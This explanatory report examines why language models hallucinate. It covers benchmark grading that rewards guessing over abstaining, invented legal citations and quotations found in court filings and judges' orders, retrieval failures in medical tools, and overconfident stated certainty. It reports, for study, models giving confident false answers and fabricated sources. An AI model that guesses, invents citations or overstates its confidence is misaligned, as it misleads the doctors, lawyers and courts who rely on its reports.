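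The exact bound is the 20% minus 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a thousand examples, the last term is above 1, so the bound is useless. With a billion, that term is half a percentage point, and the bound is about 19% when δ is zero. The bound assumes that people ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

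Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training data. The same is probably true of the usual dose of a common antibiotic, but models are probably more likely to make mistakes about a drug interaction that only one case report describes, as they are about a little-known person's birthday.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The bound applies only to base models. Developers can use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", even if it is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

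OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

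Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose among training data, methods and finished models, so a change that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions can look as if it made the model worse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that such benchmarks reinforce overconfidence during post-training.

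As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

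The doctor's decision threshold follows the same logic. If we treat a wrong answer as a false alarm with a penalty of *L* and a withheld right answer as a miss with a penalty of 1, her formula gives a threshold of *L*/(*L* + 1), which is *t*.

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and they want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has taken a step in this direction. Its Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks, with an added option to decline.

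In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations to four leading models from late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table converts their published scores into approximate numbers per 100 questions.

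| Model | Right, normal use | Right, with the method | Wrong, normal use | Wrong, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the method removed 30 wrong answers along with 7 right ones. Most users with a serious question would accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models. When the researchers stated the penalty in each question, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. For the zero penalty, they had to change the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

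Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the method, raising GPT-5's average score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A doctor who tells a chat model to answer only if it is 90% sure should therefore expect more abstentions but should not expect 90% of the remaining answers to be right.

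### Objections to the account

The claim about pretraining is better supported than the claim about grading. The bound is a theorem, but the doctor's model has also been post-trained, which can make δ large. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem is therefore weak evidence of how often a finished chat model is wrong.

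The claim that grading encourages guessing rests on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues changed how finished models were prompted and scored, but did not train similar models under different scoring rules to see which guessed more. Developers can also choose their own rewards in post-training, whatever public leaderboards measure. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked when they wrote the 2025 paper, already ranks a wrong answer below no answer in its published guidelines for its models. Leaderboards are probably one of several causes of guessing.

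The theory of one-off facts also doesn't easily explain invented references, because most publications appear in many places, yet models still make up titles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest instead that models do so because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable however developers grade their models. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof based on a classic mathematical argument. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

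Kalai and colleagues answer the general claim with a counterexample. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. This is compatible with the proof by Mohsin and colleagues, who define a hallucination as any output other than the true answer, including an abstention. Their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. The narrower definition, which excludes abstentions, is more useful for a decision aid because an abstention usually does the doctor much less harm than a wrong dose. The proof also defines the true answers to disagree with the models, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about real doses.

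The counterexample shows that a system can avoid hallucination, but not that it can do so while staying as useful as current models, since few people would want a chat model that answers only a fixed list of questions.

### What happens inside a model when it answers or abstains

Even when a model answers a question it should decline, its internal activity can contain signs that the question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, which mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have no known answer, come with a passage that lacks the answer, or need several documents, one of which is missing.

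The researchers compared each model's scores for the first token of its reply. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin means the model favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

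Each component of a model adds something to a running total that determines the token scores, so the researchers could calculate how much each one raised or lowered the margin. To find the important components, they attached an adjustable gate to each and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They did this twice, once with pressure on every gate to open and once with pressure on every gate to close. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted the pressure. About 5% of components in the median model met this criterion.

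The important components that favour answering are concentrated in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention come later. By the time the later components act, the push towards an answer is often too strong for them to reverse. When the later components were made up to three times stronger, the models answered about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but their abstention rate on answerable questions rose from 32% to 42%.

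A small separate classifier, trained on the activity of these components, was better at deciding when to abstain. It was right in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained more information about which questions they could answer than their replies showed. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that a model can abstain more sensibly without learning more facts.

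The study does not show whether grading caused the bias towards answering. It also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a person's birthday or a drug dose, the cases the statistical theory covers best. The classifier also improved decisions in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but the study included none of the leading chat models.

### How often leading models guess

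In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of whether models guess when they don't know the answer. It had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The main score gives plus one for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, since answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

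The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it answered wrongly, answered partly or abstained. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that rate at maximum effort in November 2026, in the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the firm found rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting matters too.

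Converting a hallucination rate into wrong answers per 100 questions also requires the model's accuracy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, lists an accuracy of 79% and a main score of 67 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The main score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 21 correctly, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it also failed to answer at least 21 questions in 100 correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it gave at least 12 wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, so it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

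A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. OpenAI makes a related point about answering a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so, while one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

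Hallucination rates can fall without a loss of accuracy, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy had not suffered. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% suggests that some of this gain has since been lost. In October the firm removed test questions that models had come to answer easily, which lowers accuracy but should have little effect on the hallucination rate.

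Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a model more cautious than Claude Fable 5.2 gets 60 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong, and abstains on the other 38. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model scores 58. If a wrong answer loses three points, the cautious model leads 54 to 43. If a wrong answer loses nine points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than a model that never answered, although it might abstain more often if the question stated the penalty.

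AA-Omniscience measures only false facts. Artificial Analysis measures contradictions of supplied text with a separate test, based on 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The test checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it finds a serious hallucination, even when the work meets every other requirement.

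## Invented sources, and what retrieval does and does not fix

Law has the best public record of invented sources, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges publish what they find. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline that came before a New York court in 2023. The claimant's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) reports that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, while the appeals court opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) puts the number at seven. The brief listed a real judge among those who had supposedly decided one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies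 of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the total was 2,334 by 23 November. Of the October cases, 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most cases worldwide also involve people without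 a lawyer, but that more than 800 involve lawyers.

These numbers cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. For example, courts would catch 1,000 faulty filings in a year if people filed a million documents written with AI, one in a thousand was faulty, and courts caught every faulty one. They would also catch 1,000 if people filed 100,000 such documents, one in ten was faulty, and courts caught a tenth of the faulty ones.

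The count also depends on which cases are included. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases of undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A barrister's tracker for the whole UK reached 100 cases in October, but that total includes suspected cases (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

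For the same reason, the database cannot show which lawyers or tools are the most error-prone. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, but small firms dominate the American legal profession. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, which may only reflect how many lawyers use it.

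New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits better models for most of the fall and told Robert that there are not many cases, "all things considered". The fall may well be real, but it will probably shrink as more cases are added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it then had for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been from earlier quarters. Part of the fall could also be due to lawyers being more careful, or to judges no longer bothering to write about fake citations.

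Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because a researcher can check every reference in a large collection. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. That is about one in every 750 references audited, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covered earlier years. This share is not an error rate for chat models, because the number of references that came from one is unknown.

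### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval should make a model less likely to invent legal decisions, because it supplies real ones. But it has several steps, and each can introduce its own errors.

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool whether an appeals court has ever reversed a sanction for lack of evidence of bad faith. The tool turns the question into a query, which may be a set of search terms or a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. Sometimes the model reasons about the question first and uses that reasoning in the query, so a wrong guess makes the tool search for the wrong thing. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a child who had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. The model's first guess was a parvovirus, so the tool searched for evidence about that virus and found none about ehrlichiosis.

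Software then searches a collection of documents. A common method represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The search cannot find a decision that isn't in the collection, and it may miss one that describes the same issue in different terms. It can also return passages that resemble the question but don't help answer it. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system that Kim and colleagues tested retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in its reply.

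Next, the tool selects the highest-ranked passages and gives them to the model. Similarity does not show whether a source is still valid, so a decision that a higher court has overturned can rank as high as one that still stands. Lawyers have long paid for citators, services that track what later courts did with each decision. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, a lawyer's filing relied on a repealed law and four invented cases. The fine and costs totaled $28,000, according to Charlotin.

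The model then generates its answer. The passages make accurate wording more probable, but nothing forces the answer to agree with them, so the model can misdescribe a real source. The appeals court's order in *Fletcher v. Experian* describes errors of this kind. A lawyer's brief cited a real case, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, but said that the court had reversed a sanction it had actually upheld. The brief also contained 16 invented quotations, most of them attributed to real decisions. One was "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", which sounds like something a court would write. The judges concluded that the lawyer had used AI for most or all of the brief and fined her $2,500. They did not establish which tool she had used, so the errors may not have come from one with retrieval.

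Finally, the model attaches citations to its statements. It may cite a passage that does not support the statement, or add a reference from memory rather than from the search results. In the medical study, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. As Hicks points out, the tool cannot show whether the case supports the argument, so somebody has to read the decision. Retrieval probably does most to prevent the errors that are easiest to catch. In February 2026, Elrod observed that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

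### Tests of legal research tools

Some companies have advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in a 2025 paper and found that tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)). They tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, along with GPT-4, a general model from 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use in late 2026.

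Newer tools have not eliminated the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". By Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 name a product sold to lawyers.

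Harvey, the company whose legal tasks Artificial Analysis uses, has tested how well models write briefs for American courts. In part of the test, the models could search real case law. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points that the client did not need to concede, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A harmful concession may contain no false statement, so a test for hallucinations alone would miss it. Harvey has a commercial interest in such tests, but these findings do little to promote its products.

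### An expert evaluation of retrieval in medicine

Kim and colleagues examined how evidence was used at each step of retrieval. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without retrieval. From experts' answers, they compiled 1,924 facts that a good set of replies should contain. Eighteen medical experts then judged the retrieved passages, the citations and the replies.

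The search did badly. On average, only 21.8% of the 16 highest-ranked passages for each question contained an essential fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages contained one. All the retrieved passages together supported 40.7% of the essential facts.

The models then made poor use of the search results. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant ones uncited. Of its references, 11% matched no retrieved passage. When the researchers checked a sample of these, they could not verify the existence of 13%. For Llama, 35% of references matched no retrieved passage, and the researchers could not verify the existence of 77% of those they sampled.

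Retrieval also made the replies slightly worse. Experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's replies as factual without retrieval and 62% with it. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it amounts to 12 replies out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. The study also shows how retrieval can lead a model to leave out facts. The table gives the share of essential facts that appeared in the replies, grouped by whether the search found a supporting passage and whether the model cited it.

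| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search found the right passage and the model cited it, the replies became more complete. When the search missed it, the models left out some facts that they had included when answering without search, and Llama's replies declined most. A doctor would have trouble noticing these omissions, because a reply with a missing warning can still read well and have a full list of references.

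The researchers then tried to repair the system by having the model reason about the question before searching and by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. On published diagnostic cases from *JAMA*, the improved system raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points over no retrieval, while ordinary retrieval made almost no difference. But 36% of the passages Llama cited with the improved system were still irrelevant.

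Stronger models gained less. Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, by 5 points on the *JAMA* cases and by 2.6 points on a set of medical exam questions. The improved system recovered most of both losses but never beat GPT-5.4 without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what such collections contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still lead to wrong answers.

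These results do not justify turning retrieval off, because the questions mostly test established knowledge. Retrieval is most useful for information the model cannot have learned, such as a new drug warning, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's file. Kim and colleagues also built their own system from common components, and commercial products may search better. A hospital considering such a product should therefore test it against the same model without retrieval, on the kinds of questions its doctors ask.

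### Invented material from judges and officials

A fake case in a lawyer's brief can mislead a judge, but a judge's order takes effect even if it contains one. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain. It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, according to Robinson (2026), *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later.

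Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake before the usual review. The mistaken release explains the first order better than its replacement, which still cited an appeals decision that does not exist. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case, which should expose any case that isn't real. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled his later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. It pointed to the invented material and to what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

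Charlotin lists similar cases from other courts. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law, and a German court reduced an expert's fee to zero because the expert's submission contained fabricated material.

Government lawyers have also cited invented cases. In July 2026, a federal judge rebuked the acting US Attorney General over a filing that cited a nonexistent case and that the judge thought AI had probably written (Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026)). In England, a senior crown prosecutor relied on an invented precedent before the High Court. It apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. A year earlier, a lawyer in another High Court case had cited two fake cases from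 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. People may easily mistake such an answer for a search result.

An English police officer misused a chat model in a different way, giving Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asking it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny reports that the Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, though it let the offender's four-year sentence stand. A citation checker would not have caught the problem, which was that the words weren't the witness's own.

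Outside the courts, readers usually have less reason to check sources. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes a report on AI by the consulting and accounting firm KPMG that contained many AI hallucinations. Preprint moderators and journals do check scientific papers, but Yin found that they catch only a fraction of invented references.

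## Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A reader who cannot check every statement in a reply may judge it by how confident it sounds. Suppose the emergency doctor asks a chat model which antibiotic to give the man with pneumonia, and it names one without hedging. Four signals could help her judge whether the answer is right: the probabilities the model computed for its tokens, the percentage it gives if she asks how confident it is, how well its answers agree when she repeats the question, and the tone and length of the prose. Usually she sees only the prose, which is probably the least informative of the four.

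### Four signals of confidence

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter. If a model gives the token "B" a probability of 80% on a multiple-choice question, software can record the model's confidence in B as 80%. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these replies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%. The reply "Paris" then has a probability of 50%, although the model would name Paris 95% of the time.

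Even the 95% is only the chance that the model gives this answer. If most of the training texts repeated a myth, a model could also give that myth a probability of 95%.

A technique called P(True) avoids the problem of wording. Software shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "True" and "False". But chat products don't normally show users token probabilities, and companies don't always supply them to programmers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails* (2026).

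Users can ask a chat model how confident it is, but the percentage it gives may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models mostly stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, the best of the nine, and was close to useless for the other eight, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.61. GPT-4o's token probabilities did better, with an AUC of 0.87. It was right on 98% of the questions where its token probability rounded to 100%, and on 66% of the rest.

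Researchers measure agreement by asking a model the same question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning (usually with another language model), and took the share in the largest group as the confidence. Grouping by meaning allows for differences in wording, but the method needs 50 replies per question and is uninformative at a temperature of zero, where the replies should all be the same. A model that gives the same wrong dose 50 times would also get a confidence of 100%, because the method misses consistent mistakes, a limitation that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

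The tone of a model's answer is easy to read, but it depends partly on the style the model learned in post-training and on any instructions in the prompt. Neither has much to do with whether the answer is right.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of 90% for five of them and 60% for the other five.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
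|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The Brier score is the average of these squared errors, which here is (0.85 + 1.40)/10, or 0.225. A perfect score is 0, and stating 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into confidence bands, usually ten, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and weight it by the band's share of the answers. The two bands here have gaps of 10 and 20 points, and each holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 points.

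A language model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, just as a mortality score can be calibrated by giving every patient the average risk. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about language models. If this model had stated 60%, its overall accuracy, every time, its ECE would have been zero. Its Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would have worsened slightly, to 0.24. Its AUC, which measures only that separation, would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.5.

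Someone with a record of past answers can correct the percentages, as with a risk score. Reading 90% as 80% and 60% as 40% would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20 without changing the AUC.

### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because correcting a probability that is too high or too low reduces the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining also tends to calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of a whole answer, as long as the model can predict its own likely answers before it generates the first word.

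The researchers tested this theory in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of reply. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even very small ones did well. When they reasoned step by step through maths problems, they were underconfident. The most common answer was often right even though many of the 50 replies gave a different one. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

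Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, does not push it towards calibration in the same way. Suppose the model's favoured answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a right answer scores one point. Always giving that answer scores 0.6 points on average, while giving it 60% of the time and another answer 40% of the time scores at most 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model to give the same answer every time, so the rate at which its repeated answers agree rises towards 100% while accuracy stays at 60%.

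How much post-training worsens calibration depends on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. Training on examples uses the same penalty as pretraining, which probably explains the difference.

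*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The average expected calibration error of their token probabilities was 6 points after pretraining and 19 points after post-training. It rose to 22 points with the chat format, in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the models became much more overconfident. The difference remained when the models were asked to give their confidence as a percentage.

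The researchers also asked each model how likely an answer was to be right, showing the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The stated percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A doctor could try pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking there how likely it is to be right, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

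### Measurements on recent models

Some leading chat models state confidence percentages that match their accuracy fairly well on medical exam questions, despite their post-training. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

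| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 4 points for skin questions and 14 for social and preventive medicine. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few points on 100 questions by chance, so the skin result is about as good as this test can show.

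ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an ECE of 10 points does not mean at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, as Boie and colleagues claim it does. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer and was always right would have an ECE of 10 points and no wrong answers.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also found GPT-5 well calibrated, on 500 questions from the same collection. It got 83% right, with an average stated confidence of 81%. GPT-4o got 78% right with 91% confidence, and Mistral-7B got 50% right with 99% confidence. When the researchers added warnings that clinical details might be missing, without actually removing any, neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. They count the steady confidence as a failure, but a calibrated model should keep its confidence about the same when its accuracy hardly changes.

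In a second, more worrying experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong options 81% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose a wrong option less often, 62% of the time, but with an average confidence of 86%. The new option was a little misleading, because the questions contained as much information as before and only the right answer was missing. A model might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option, but it should then have stated low confidence. A doctor who asks a chat model to choose between two wrong diagnoses could likewise get a confident answer.

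Good average calibration can also hide overconfidence on some kinds of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model tested was mildly underconfident overall, with 100% accuracy in most conditions. In moderate cases of Alzheimer-type illness with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in four of nine trials but stated an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable error rate, but a doctor is more likely to seek a second opinion on such a case than on an easy one.

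Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparison.

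Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, was the worst at 0.367, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Models look much more overconfident on questions selected for difficulty. On Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), calibration errors in August 2025 ranged from 34 to 89 points, by a measure similar to ECE. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed or answered no better than chance. Even a model well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on a set chosen this way.

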